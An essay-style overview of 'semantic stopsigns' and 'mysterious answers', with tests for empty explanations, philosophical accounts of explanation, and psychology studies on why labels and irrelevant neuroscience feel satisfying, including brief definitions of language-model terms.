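# Words that look like explanations, from vital force to "emergence", "intelligence" and "just next-token prediction"

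## What semantic stopsigns and mysterious answers are

A word is a semantic stopsign when it keeps the person using it from asking the obvious next question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, set out the idea in August 2007 on the blog Overcoming Bias. That month he also described a related idea, the mysterious answer, which is a proposed explanation that fits any outcome, describes no inner mechanism and leaves the phenomenon as puzzling as before. Critics have objected on one of these grounds to "vital force" in biology, to "emergence" and "intelligence", and recently to "just next-token prediction" as an account of AI systems.

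*Semantic Stopsigns* (Yudkowsky, 2007) begins with a fable in which a child asks an adult where a rock came from. The adult answers that it was chipped off the boulder in the middle of the village. The boulder probably rolled off the mountain, the mountain is the bones of Ymir, a giant in Norse myth, and Ymir came from a great abyss, Ginnungagap. When the child asks where the abyss came from, the adult says, "Never ask that question." In the cases Yudkowsky then discusses, a single word has the same effect as this explicit ban, and the person who uses it may not notice that a question is left over.

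He credits the idea to Jonathan Wallace and cites two of his pieces. "God as a Semantical Signpost" apparently dates from October 1995. "God vs. God" seems to be part of *Year Zero*. The October 2012 issue of Wallace's web magazine, The Ethical Spectacle, lists *Year Zero* among its permanent exhibits.

Wallace's example was God, and Yudkowsky applies it to the puzzle of the First Cause, or what started everything. Physicists trace events back to the Big Bang. If asked why that happened, someone may reply that time itself began there, but this assumes the laws of physics, and one can ask where those came from. If our world is a computer simulation, the computer runs under some other world's laws, and the same question applies to them. At this point some people say "God". Yudkowsky doesn't try to solve the puzzle but asks why anyone feels that this answer helps, when "Where did God come from?"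 follows as directly as all the earlier questions, and "God is uncaused" gets the inquirer no further than "time began with the Big Bang" did. Wallace suggested that the word hardly asserts anything here and instead acts as a traffic signal against thinking any further.

A commenter on the essay called this a disingenuous account of the First Cause argument. The commenter said its defenders stop at God because they believe God exists necessarily, but found it hard to tell what that claim means. Another replied that the obvious next question is then "Why is God necessary?" Both have a point. The word "God" is a stopsign only for someone who thinks saying it settles the question. A theologian who argues for God's necessity has plainly considered where God came from, even if the argument is weak.

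A commenter in *Seq Rerun Semantic Stopsigns* (2011), a thread for rereading the essay, proposed that people feel finished with a religious answer because they judge it by the rules of a different genre. A ghost as the murderer ruins a detective story but fits in a fairy tale. Similarly, people object to an incomprehensible answer in physics but expect one from religion. On that account, the believer is applying a different standard rather than obeying a stop signal. Yudkowsky supports Wallace's reading with an invented dialogue and anecdote rather than records of how people talk, so his essay gives no way to choose between the two readings.

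Yudkowsky expects some of his readers to be atheists, so he turns next to politics. Should a government supervise parents' choice of genes for their children? If raising a child's intelligence is expensive, should the state help with access, so that no cognitive elite forms? Will product-liability lawsuits really keep corporations from building harmful nanotechnology? An acquaintance of his answered every such question with "Liberal democracy!" and regarded anyone who asked how well democracies had coped with problems this tricky as an autocrat or worse. If somebody had proposed letting the Coca-Cola corporation handle the matter, Yudkowsky writes, the same man would have immediately asked what the company would do and why anyone should trust it. Readers can check their own answers by substituting a word they have no loyalty to and seeing whether questions occur to them.

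Two readers thought the example unfair, since liberal democracy has a better record than anything else people have tried. That is a respectable answer to "How well has it done?", a question the acquaintance, in Yudkowsky's telling, would not answer.

### Two restrictions, and an objection

Yudkowsky limited the idea in ways that later users tend to forget. "No word is a stopsign of itself", he writes; it depends on whether the word has that effect on a particular person. A word has the effect when the person fails to consider the obvious next question. Strong feeling is not enough. Yudkowsky dislikes terrorists, but the word "terrorists" does not stop him from thinking, though he admits that "intelligence" once did. He explains that without these limits, "it's just a stopsign" becomes an all-purpose reply to anything one dislikes.

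Within a year, the definition no longer referred to a particular person. Robert Link (2008), in a message headed *Semantic Stopsigns*, recommended the essay to a mailing list and defined the term as "a concept beyond which folks stop inquiry". By December 2013, participants in a discussion thread, *Personal examples of semantic stopsigns*, were collecting phrases such as "humans are stupid", "should", "it's complicated" and "it is obvious". Others in the thread objected that many of these phrases are just polite ways out of a boring conversation. One participant imagined a poll that asks Americans to name the main problem with their health care system in one sentence, and suspected that people who reply "it's complicated" might have more to say than the rest.

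Another nominated a phrase that the critics themselves favour, "But it doesn't predict anything". Calling an idea empty in this way can itself stop inquiry. Physicists use the phrase to dismiss debates about foundations, yet such debates about quantum mechanics helped to produce the Bell inequalities, which made part of the dispute testable by experiment.

Yudkowsky's later essay *Conversation Halters* (2010) lists ten tactics for cutting off a debate, including appeals to humility, personal freedom and absolute certainty. A debater may use one of these precisely because they foresee the other person's next question, whereas a stopsign in the 2007 sense stops the thinker's own questions.

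The sharpest objection in the comments on the original essay concerns the word "failure". A reader argued that nobody can pursue every question in a lifetime of seventy-odd years, so someone who leaves the origin of the Big Bang alone because the origin of ethics matters more to them has not been fooled. On this view, people have hit a semantic stopsign when they *refuse* to consider the question and believe that the stopping point is inviolable. Another reader had the opposite trouble. He could not stop returning to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, and it had nearly driven him mad.

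The objection is correct that stopping is often sensible. But a test based on refusal would miss the case that interested Yudkowsky most, the person who never notices that there is more to ask. His own wording probably covers both cases. A reader who sets the Big Bang aside has considered the next question, since they can say what it is and why they are leaving it. Someone stopped by a semantic stopsign couldn't do this, or would be angry at being asked to.

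Another commenter compared some stopsigns to a note in the unexplored part of a map. The word "abiogenesis", meaning the origin of life from non-living matter, explains nothing by itself, but it indicates that the chain of parents and offspring ends somewhere and that a different kind of explanation is needed past that point.

### Mysterious answers

Whether a word is a stopsign depends on the speaker, and even a good theory can serve as one. A reader of *Semantic Stopsigns* remarked that "evolution" and "the Big Bang" are stopsigns if someone says them to prevent further questions. Yudkowsky's companion essay looks at the content of the answer instead. Its main example is the vital force, which was supposed to set living matter in motion and so explain why a hand moves when its owner wants it to. He calls theories like this "mysterious answers to mysterious questions" and gives four signs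 of them.

1. The explanation stops curiosity without guiding expectation. A believer in the vital force cannot work out in advance whether a moving hand will give off heat or absorb it, and could credit the force in either case.
2. The hypothesis has no moving parts. The force may be present or absent, and it may cause this or that, but nothing inside it accounts for its behaving one way and not another.
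3. The people who offer the explanation cherish their ignorance. They say with pride that the phenomenon defeats ordinary science, or that it is unlike merely mundane things.
4. After the answer, the phenomenon is still a mystery, as wonderfully inexplicable as it was at the start.

These signs are not equally important. Pride in a mystery is a trait of the people who hold a theory, and a modest person can hold an equally empty one. A lack of moving parts is also weaker evidence against a theory than it seems. One reader pointed out that "electricity is electrons" would explain nothing on its own, and that the equations that come with it make it an explanation. Physicists know of no smaller parts inside an electron, but this doesn't weaken the theory, because they can calculate with it. The first sign therefore matters most, which is whether the answer makes some outcomes more expected than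 others.

The list rests on Yudkowsky's claim that a phenomenon can be mysterious *to* somebody but never in itself. If I do not know how a conjuror's trick works, that is a fact about me. The conjuror is not puzzled, and she would find no extra ingredient of strangeness if she took the props apart. He concludes that mystery belongs to questions and not to answers. An answer is supposed to remove ignorance, and a mysterious answer only gives the ignorance a name and treats it as a substance or a force in the world. Some questions may stay open for good, but even then "it is a mystery" only describes the state of the inquiry and does not answer the question.

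### Describing, naming and explaining

People do three different things when they talk about a phenomenon, and empty explanations usually come from mistaking one for another. An electric kettle will do as an example.

To describe something is to say what happens. For example, a kettle clicks and turns itself off a few seconds after the water boils, whether it is full or half full. A description can be very exact. It can also support forecasts, since anyone who has watched the kettle for a week knows what it will do tomorrow.

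Naming the pattern means giving it a label, such as "automatic shut-off". The label helps shoppers tell kettles that have this feature from those that don't, and it lets people talk about the feature before they know how it works. A *placeholder term* is a name for a cause or process whose workings nobody yet knows.

Here, explaining an effect means saying how it comes about. In a kettle, steam from the boiling water passes along a channel to a strip of two metals, which expand by different amounts when heated. The strip bends and trips the switch that turns the kettle off. This is a *mechanism*, a set of parts and activities organised so that one can follow how they produce the effect. Knowing the mechanism, we can also predict that the kettle may go on boiling if the lid is left open, because the steam escapes into the room. We might not have learned that from a week of watching.

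Suppose a child asks why the kettle turns itself off, and a parent says, "Because it has an automatic shut-off." The answer is true, and the name is a good one, but it does not explain why the kettle turns off because it only names what the child already observed. An explanation does not have to describe a mechanism, as the electron's equations show, but it does have to add something to the original description.

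### Some terms from artificial intelligence

The gap between describing and explaining is unusually large for AI systems, because nobody writes their behaviour by hand. A *language model* is a program that has learned from a great deal of text which pieces of text tend to go together, and can use this to write, answer questions and produce computer code. It handles text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. What the model does with them depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Training* automatically adjusts these numbers, repeatedly, so that the model makes fewer errors on example text. Most language models are trained on next-token prediction, which means guessing the next token from the ones before it. Developers choose the training task and the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify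 how models learn but not what they learn.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports the figures for one training run. The model, Steerling-8B, was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, using 320 specialised processors for about 21 days. Unusually for a language model, it learns to restore tokens hidden at various places in a text rather than predict the next one, but the records kept of its training are typical. After every 50 billion tokens, the developers saved a copy and tested it on five *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test questions with known answers, which produce scores that can be compared between models.

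*Scale* means the number of parameters in a model and the amount of text and computing power used to train it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers continue to train larger models with improved performance, and that gains increasingly come from "post-training", the techniques applied after the initial training. It also reports that leading systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggle to count the objects in a picture, and it calls this unevenness "jagged". "Jagged" is a good name for a well-described pattern, and would become an empty explanation only if someone said that a model miscounts *because* its abilities are jagged.

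*Interpretability* is the attempt to get from such descriptions to explanations by finding out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Its mechanistic branch studies the computations inside the network. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. The Steerling run provides a small example. The model's error on text kept out of training fell quickly through the first half of the run and then levelled off, while results on the five benchmarks followed different patterns. Calling the flat stretch a plateau doesn't explain it. An explanation would have to identify what inside the model had stopped changing, or had kept changing without reducing the error.

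## How to test whether a word explains anything

A science book for American first-graders had pictures of a wind-up toy dog, a real dog and a motorbike, each with the question "What makes it move?" The physicist Richard Feynman looked up the answer in the teacher's edition, which was "energy makes it move". In *What is Science?* (1969), first given as a talk to science teachers in 1966, he complained that a child who learns this answer learns nothing about the dog. There are several ways to check whether he was right, and they work on other words too.

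The easiest test is to delete the word and see whether the sentence loses any information. If a book tells a child that a toy dog moves "because of energy", deleting that phrase leaves "The dog moves", which the child could already see. If the book had said "because of a spring", the same deletion would have removed a fact about the inside of the toy. Yudkowsky suggests this exercise in *The Futility of Emergence* for any sentence that contains the adjective "emergent".

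In the same essay he suggests replacing the word with "magic". "Magic makes the dog move" leads a child to expect exactly what "energy makes the dog move" did. But "magic" sounds silly, so a sentence may seem to have lost its content when it has only lost its scientific tone. Feynman avoids this problem by using a nonsense word. Retelling the textbook story in *Surely, You are Joking, Mr Feynman* (Feynman and Leighton, 1985), he tries "Wakalixes makes it go", which works as well as the version with "energy".

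Feynman's main test is to ask the pupil what she now knows about the dog's motion, without letting her use the word "energy". He thought she would have nothing to say, because the book had taught her only a definition. "Inertia", as his father taught it to him, does much better, because the whole lesson can be given without the word, though it takes a little longer. As a boy, Feynman noticed that a ball in his wagon rolled to the back when he pulled the wagon, and he asked why. His father said that nobody knows, but that things standing still tend to stay still and moving things tend to keep moving. He added that, if you look closely, the ball does move forward a bit, only not as fast as the wagon. Feynman ran back to look and saw that it did.

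Yudkowsky recommends a similar ban for arguments in an essay about the board game Taboo, collected at Read the Sequences. In his example, two people disagree about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. When they can't say "sound", one claims that the tree causes vibrations in the air, the other claims that nobody has an experience of hearing, and they have nothing left to argue about. He also bans synonyms. Otherwise, our pupil could obey Feynman by saying that the dog "has the power to move", which would still tell us nothing.

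Another test is to name an outcome that the claim rules out. Feynman pointed out that you could equally well say "energy makes it stop", so neither a walking dog nor a motionless one counts against the textbook's explanation. But if a spring drives the dog, the dog shouldn't start walking before someone winds it or keep walking for hours afterwards.

The last test is to ask what would happen if somebody changed one part. A child who has opened the toy dog can say that it will not walk as far with a weaker spring, and that its legs will not move if a gear is missing. The word "energy" doesn't identify any part she could change. Feynman advised the teachers to take the toy apart and look.

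A physicist who says "energy" can calculate how far up a slope the dog could climb, and for her the word would pass every test above. But Feynman called energy a very subtle concept that is hard to understand well enough to deduce anything correctly from it.

### The metal plate

A well-known story about a scientific word used in this way comes from Yudkowsky's *Fake Explanations*, which credits it to an online collection of science jokes. A physics instructor shows his students a square metal plate next to a hot radiator. They touch it and find that the side by the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. When he asks why, some suggest air currents, others suggest strange metals in the plate, and nobody says "I don't know" or "This seems impossible". The instructor had turned the plate around before they came in.

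Yudkowsky imagines a plate that is cooler on the side near a radiator, and a student who stammers that this might be "because of the heat conduction and so". Heat conduction normally leads us to expect the side near the radiator to be warmer. If the student also uses it to explain why that side is cooler, then for this student it could explain any pattern of temperatures, and "magic" would do as well. A physicist would measure the plate at several points and times. She could then use the equation for the spread of heat to work out most of the other temperatures from a few readings, and she might conclude that the plate had been in equilibrium until someone turned it around two and a half minutes ago.

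Several commenters defended the student. They said that heat conduction is a well-understood process with known equations and is part of the true answer, so the student at least knew where to start. Another commenter replied that anyone who knows the equations should see that they don't predict a warmer far side, and that for anyone else the phrase is a password learned in class.

I think the defenders are right about the phrase, but their critic is right that the students shouldn't have used it as an answer. Heat conduction rules out what the students felt, at least for an ordinary plate that nobody has moved. If they had followed the idea one step further, they would have had good reason to suspect a trick.

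### Putting numbers on it

Probabilities let us compare an empty word with a mechanism exactly. Suppose somebody winds up the toy dog, removes the gear that connects the spring to the legs, and lets go, and that there are four possible outcomes. Someone who knows only that "energy makes it move" has an explanation that is compatible with all four and no reason to favour one, so we give each 25%. Someone who has looked inside expects the spring to run down with a whirr while the legs stay still. She gives this outcome 85% and each of the others 5%, in case something jams or she has misjudged the gears.

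| Outcome | "Energy" | Mechanism | Mechanism's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring runs down, legs stay still | 25% | 85% | +1.8 bits |
| Dog walks as before | 25% | 5% | −2.3 bits |
| Dog walks slowly | 25% | 5% | −2.3 bits |
| Spring stays wound, legs stay still | 25% | 5% | −2.3 bits |

The last column uses the scoring rule from Yudkowsky's *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*. A forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, scores are in bits, and a one-bit lead means she gave the outcome twice the probability that another forecaster did. If the mechanism is right, it scores log2(0.85/0.25), or about 1.8 bits, more than the word. If it is wrong, it loses to the word by about 2.3 bits, because log2(0.05/0.25) is about −2.3.

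Under a logarithmic scoring rule, people do best on average by stating the probabilities they really believe. A simpler rule, which pays in proportion to the probability placed on the winner, rewards exaggeration. Yudkowsky gives the example of a light that flashes red 60% of the time and blue and green 20% each. Under the simpler rule, a player who honestly bets 60 cents on red and 20 on each of the others earns 44 cents a round on average, while one who bets the whole dollar on red earns 60. Logarithmic scores also add up correctly. If I give 60% to one event and 25% to a second event given the first, I have given 15% to the pair, and my total score is the same whether you score the events together or separately.

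A prediction based on the mechanism loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right, so it has to be right fairly often. The person who looked inside gains about 1.15 bits per trial on average if her 85% is accurate. If she were right less than about 57% of the time, she would do worse than someone who knew nothing and spread the chances evenly.

The ratio inside the logarithm is the *Bayes factor*, which measures how far a result should shift our belief between two hypotheses. Here it is 0.85/0.25, or 3.4, if the spring runs down. Someone who first thought the two accounts equally likely should then favour the mechanism by 3.4 to 1, a probability of about 77%. If the dog walks as before, the factor is 0.05/0.25, or one fifth, and the probability of the mechanism falls to about 17%. Bayes factors from separate trials multiply. Three successes in a row give a factor of about 39,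 but one success and one failure give 0.68, which slightly favours the person who knew nothing.

The factor only determines how far to shift belief, so the starting point matters too. Yudkowsky imagines an experiment that can give any whole number from 0 to 99 and gives 51. A precise theory gave 51 a probability of 90%. A vague theory gave 90% to "somewhere in the fifties", or 9% to each number. Pure ignorance gave it 1%. The result therefore favours the precise theory over the vague one by ten to one. But a hundred such precise theories were possible, so this one deserved little belief beforehand, and Yudkowsky starts the precise theory, the vague theory and ignorance at odds of 1 to 10 to 200. After one 51, ignorance is still the most probable of the three, but after a second, the precise theory has a probability of 89%.

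Giving the word 25% for each outcome was generous, since people who use an empty word rarely commit to numbers in advance. They wait for the result and then feel that the word fits it. Nothing limits this feeling, so the same person could find that "energy" fits each of the four outcomes completely, which would add up to 400%. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about the students with the plate, who would never have predicted that the near side would be cool but found explanations for it once they had felt it.

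### When prediction is the wrong standard

A word can pass the deletion and substitution tests and still explain very little. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both tests to the sentence "The quicksort algorithm is a recursive algorithm". Quicksort is a method for putting a list in order, and a recursive method works by applying itself to smaller versions of the same problem. If we delete "recursive" or replace it with "magical", the sentence loses information, because a person looking for the algorithm could no longer use it to rule out methods that aren't recursive. But even with the word, the sentence doesn't explain how quicksort sorts a list, so nobody could write the algorithm from it alone.

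A claim can also be useful when it makes few predictions. "It's clockwork" rules out batteries, magnets and a hidden string, and gives us a reason to look for a key, though we can't use it to predict how the toy dog will walk. It is the beginning of an explanation that still lacks the details of the gears. Other claims are useful because they connect facts we already knew. Feynman's father would have said that the dog moves because the sun is shining. A child can object that it moves because she wound it up. But she could wind it because she had eaten, and her food grew in sunlight. The same chain covers the real dog and the motorbike, since petrol holds energy that plants took from the sun long ago. The child learns nothing about the gears from this answer, but Feynman preferred it to the textbook's because she can dispute it. He mentions the tides as a challenge he might raise later.

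Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about how closely explanation is tied to prediction. Carl Hempel, who tied them very closely, held that a scientific explanation is an argument whose true premises include at least one law of nature and whose conclusion is the event to be explained, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*. For example, we can deduce where Mars will be on a later date from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's present position and velocity. On this view, the explanation works because it shows that the event was to be expected. Where the laws give only probabilities, Hempel required the event to be highly probable. Taking penicillin can explain John Jones's recovery from a streptococcal infection if most infected people who take it recover, but not if fewer than half do.

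Requiring an explanation to cite a law that would have predicted the event seems too strict. A person who asks why there is ink on the carpet will be satisfied to hear that someone's knee hit the desk and tipped the inkwell over, although the answer cites no law and nobody would have forecast the accident. The philosopher Michael Scriven used this case against Hempel, who replied that saying the knee "caused" the spill implies that some law connects knees and inkwells. Perhaps it does, but people understood how ink gets spilled long before anyone could have stated such a law.

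Chance events are harder for Hempel. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* describes a radioactive source that will kill a cat if an atom decays. If the atom decays and the cat dies, we naturally say that the source explains the death, however unlikely the decay was. The notes sketch a condition based on philosopher James Woodward's work on causation. Roughly, the source explains the death if the source was present and the cat died, if the cat would not have died without the source, and if such a source has some chance of killing a cat on other occasions too. That chance can be low, so someone who predicted that the cat would live can still explain why it died.

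Prediction can also be too weak a standard. In one of Hempel's own examples, every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald. Anyone who knows this can predict with complete confidence that a given member has no hair, and would get a perfect score under the logarithmic rule, but membership does not explain anyone's baldness. Hempel excluded the case by requiring a law of nature, then found that he could not say what separates a law from a generalisation that merely happens to be true. A quicker test is to ask what would happen if we changed who was on the board. A man with a full head of hair would not go bald because he joined.

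The philosopher Wesley Salmon came to think that an explanation has to identify the process that produced the event. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* contrasts this with Hempel's account, which describes an explanation's logical form and leaves out any physical connection between the event and the facts meant to explain it. On Salmon's view, the spring and gears explain the dog's walk because they push its legs.

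Someone can understand a process without being able to predict everything it does. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of a car's differential, the set of gears that lets the wheels on either side turn at different speeds. A person who understands the gears can predict very precisely how they will turn while their teeth interlock, and knows that those predictions no longer apply once the teeth wear down and slip. A simulation of every atom would predict the slipping too, but a driver who wanted to know why the outer wheel can turn faster on a bend would learn more from an explanation of the gears.

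## Why an empty explanation can feel satisfying

The idea of a semantic stopsign depends on people finding an explanation more satisfying when it contains a suitable word, even if they learn nothing from the word, and then asking fewer questions. Psychologists have tested the claim about satisfaction many times, and it holds up fairly well, although the effects are modest. There is much less evidence that people ask fewer questions, because experimenters usually had them rate an explanation without examining what they wanted to know next.

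### Giving a tendency a name

*The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) provides the most direct test of a label. In one of its stories, a man named Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokes that he should have it. Some participants read that Randy did this because he has a tendency to imitate people and obey commands. Others read that he did it because he has "Depathapy", which the text described as the same tendency. The psychologists had invented the word, so participants couldn't have known anything about it beforehand.

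Each of the three experiments had 160 American adults, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read one story and rated the explanation from 1 (not at all satisfying) to 7 (very satisfying). The experiments differed only in the wording around the name.

| How the text described the tendency | Average rating with the name | Average rating without it |
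|---|---|---|
| "a tendency to…" | 4.40 | 3.40 |
| "a condition that is defined by a tendency to…" | 4.39 | 3.58 |
| "a condition that causes a tendency to…" | 4.08 | 3.74 |

The name made a clear difference in the first two experiments but no statistically significant difference in the third. Giffin and her colleagues conclude that people take a name as a sign that an underlying cause exists, so the name adds nothing when the text already says there is one. Participants' answers to other questions fit this account. In the first two experiments, people who saw the name agreed more strongly that everyone with the tendency shares a common cause, and this belief statistically accounted for part of the name's effect.

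The last figure in the table, 3.74, may be a misprint. The paper reports that the explanation without a name was rated significantly higher in the third experiment than in the second (t = 2.60). But with 80 people in each group and ratings this spread out, a rise from 3.58 to 3.74 would give a t of only about 0.5. An average near 4.3 would fit both that result and the paper's test of whether the name mattered less in the third experiment. If 3.74 is correct, the name's advantage shrank only from 0.81 to 0.34 points, which could easily be chance, and the evidence for the hidden-cause account is weaker than the paper suggests.

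If the account is right, the participants were not foolish to treat a name as some evidence of a cause, since doctors often name a condition because they suspect that the cases have something in common. But the participants still didn't know what the cause was, and here an experimenter had made the name up. Even with the name, their average satisfaction rating was barely above 4, the midpoint of the scale.

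Other psychologists have since reproduced the label effect with the same kind of story. But the stories all concern odd human behaviour, and people are especially ready to believe that a mental disorder has an inner essence. Giffin and colleagues warn that a name might have no such effect in mathematics, where nobody expects a concept to have a hidden cause.

A word may also make an explanation more satisfying because it is in common use. In *Explaining without Information*, Hemmatian and Sloman report four experiments on what they call "entrenchment", meaning whether a person's community commonly uses a label. People judged explanations with unentrenched labels to be less comprehensive and less natural. They did so even when the label only named the thing it was supposed to explain, so they could not have preferred entrenched labels for being more informative. They also did so when a group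 of experts had coined the unentrenched label, which suggests that approval from a few specialists does not make up for a lack of general use.

It is harder to say whether common use also explains the appeal of "Depathapy". Giffin and her colleagues found that people who had seen the name in Randy's story were not significantly more likely to agree that experts recognise the disorder, so they may not have assumed that doctors use the word. The two teams also asked for different judgements. Even if a strange word makes an explanation sound unnatural, a familiar one may not make people feel that they understand.

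### Irrelevant neuroscience

People who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. A good explanation is that they have trouble taking another person's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. A bad one is that they make more mistakes when judging other people's knowledge than their own, which only restates the finding. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) wrote good and bad explanations for 18 such phenomena, then made a second version of each explanation by adding irrelevant neuroscience. For the curse of knowledge, they added that brain scans link it to frontal lobe circuitry "known to be involved in self-knowledge".

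The study tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. Adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added.

The fullest account of a replication is *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024). One of the team had used the curse of knowledge as an example in a lecture course at the University of Göttingen since 2008. In total, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of it, good or bad, with or without neuroscience, on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly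 changed that of the bad one, which went from −0.04 to 0.07. The results varied a lot from year to year, and the overall pattern stabilized only after about 400 ratings, whereas the original study had 22 students.

Since the classroom result came from a single item, the team then used all 18 in an online study that was preregistered, meaning they published their plan in advance. They hoped for 1,000 participants and got usable ratings from 430, ranging from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. As in 2008, the added neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, but this time there was no sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which pooled 60 experiments with 13,800 people and found a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople.

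So the effect is real, but smaller and less consistent than its fame suggests. In the online study, the choice of phenomenon affected ratings about as much as the quality of the explanation did. On a scale from −3 to 3, the good explanations averaged 0.89 and the bad ones 0.20, even though the bad ones only restated the phenomenon. Some experienced academics gave the bad ones two or three points. Many people seem to accept a restatement as an explanation even when it doesn't mention the brain.

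Some of the neuroscience's appeal may come from a wider preference for explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers on six sciences, from physics to social science. Participants gave higher ratings to explanations that included irrelevant language from the next science down, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. The effect was somewhat stronger when neuroscience was added to psychology. As with "Depathapy", people may be responding to a hint that there is a lower-level cause. Looking for such a cause is often a good idea, but it is a mistake to give an explanation credit for one before anyone has said how it works.

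In *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, Farah and Hook found little evidence for the popular idea that pictures of brains are what impress people. They pointed out that the 2008 experiments, which writers sometimes cite for this idea, did not test pictures.

### Overestimating what one understands

An empty explanation would be easier to accept if people were bad at noticing gaps in their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested whether they are in 2002. They taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation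 and rated their understanding again.

Rozenblit and Keil found that participants claimed to understand things better before they tried to explain them than afterwards, and called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found the illusion in experts and in children. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, for instance, Mills and Keil (2004) tested children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade.

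Psychologists disagree about what the fall in ratings means. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. Somebody who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, a person who rates their understanding of a zipper highly may mean that they know how to use one. Rozenblit and Keil trained participants to use the rating scale, which should have reduced this confusion but may not have removed it.

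Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing can expose the illusion of understanding something unrelated. If trying to explain a zipper makes me less sure that I understand can openers, finding a specific gap in my knowledge of can openers can't be the only reason. The attempt may have made me more modest in general or reminded me what a full explanation requires.

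These experiments show that people can feel they understand a mechanism until someone asks them to spell it out. They don't show that empty words cause this illusion, because none of the participants were given one. Feynman suggested that teachers test understanding in a similar way, by asking a pupil to explain the toy dog without saying "energy".

Answers from AI systems might make the problem worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people tend to count what they can easily look up, or get from an AI, as things they already know. They may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. This is a plausible argument rather than an experimental result. One could test it by asking people to rate their understanding after reading an AI's answer, then checking how much of the mechanism they can explain without looking at the answer.

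### Whether people stop asking

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment on empty reasons. An experimenter approached 120 adults who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, some also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", and the rest heard a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

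| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to a small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Agreed to a large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and her colleagues concluded that when little is at stake, people follow a script and respond to the form of a reason without attending to its content. Popular retellings often leave out that the empty reason made no difference when the favour was large, and that the groups were small. For the small favour, 9 of 15 people agreed when given no reason and 14 of 15 agreed when given the empty one, a difference of five people.

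The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, pooled the two sizes of favour and got agreement rates of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with an empty reason and 62.5% with a real one. The empty reason's advantage of 12.5 percentage points had a standard error of about 11, so he saw no reason to expect it to replicate. He also describes Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), a partial replication that did not reproduce the original pattern. In one of its studies, people agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick, so they were evidently listening. Langer's team replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is surely true but much weaker than the claim that made the experiment famous.

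We would learn little about curiosity from even a perfect replication of the copier study, because nobody at the copier was trying to understand anything. A person who lets a stranger go first may have noticed that the reason was silly and decided that five pages weren't worth an argument.

*Science demands explanation, religion tolerates mystery* (Liquin, Metz and Lombrozo, 2020) is a better guide to when people leave a question alone. The researchers asked laypeople how much scientific and religious claims need an explanation, and whether it is acceptable to leave the explanation a mystery. People demanded explanations more in science, for example of why the Earth goes around the sun, and tolerated mystery more in religion. The researchers traced the difference partly to beliefs about whether humans could understand the answer and whether the same answer is true for everyone, and partly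 to norms about whether anyone should pursue it.

This somewhat supports the view of a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay that believers judge religious answers by the rules of a different genre. It does not rule out Yudkowsky's reading, since people could have learned the norm from others who used "God" as a stopsign. The researchers compared subjects of inquiry rather than words, and they recorded what people thought about asking questions but not whether they asked any.

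A person who is satisfied with an explanation may still be curious. In their review *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, Lombrozo and Liquin (2023) report that people are more curious about a "why" question when they expect to learn something useful from the answer, and more satisfied with an explanation that seems to support useful learning. In *Motivated to learn*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2022) point out that we might expect the pleasure of a good explanation to encourage further inquiry, much as a good meal brings a customer back to a restaurant.

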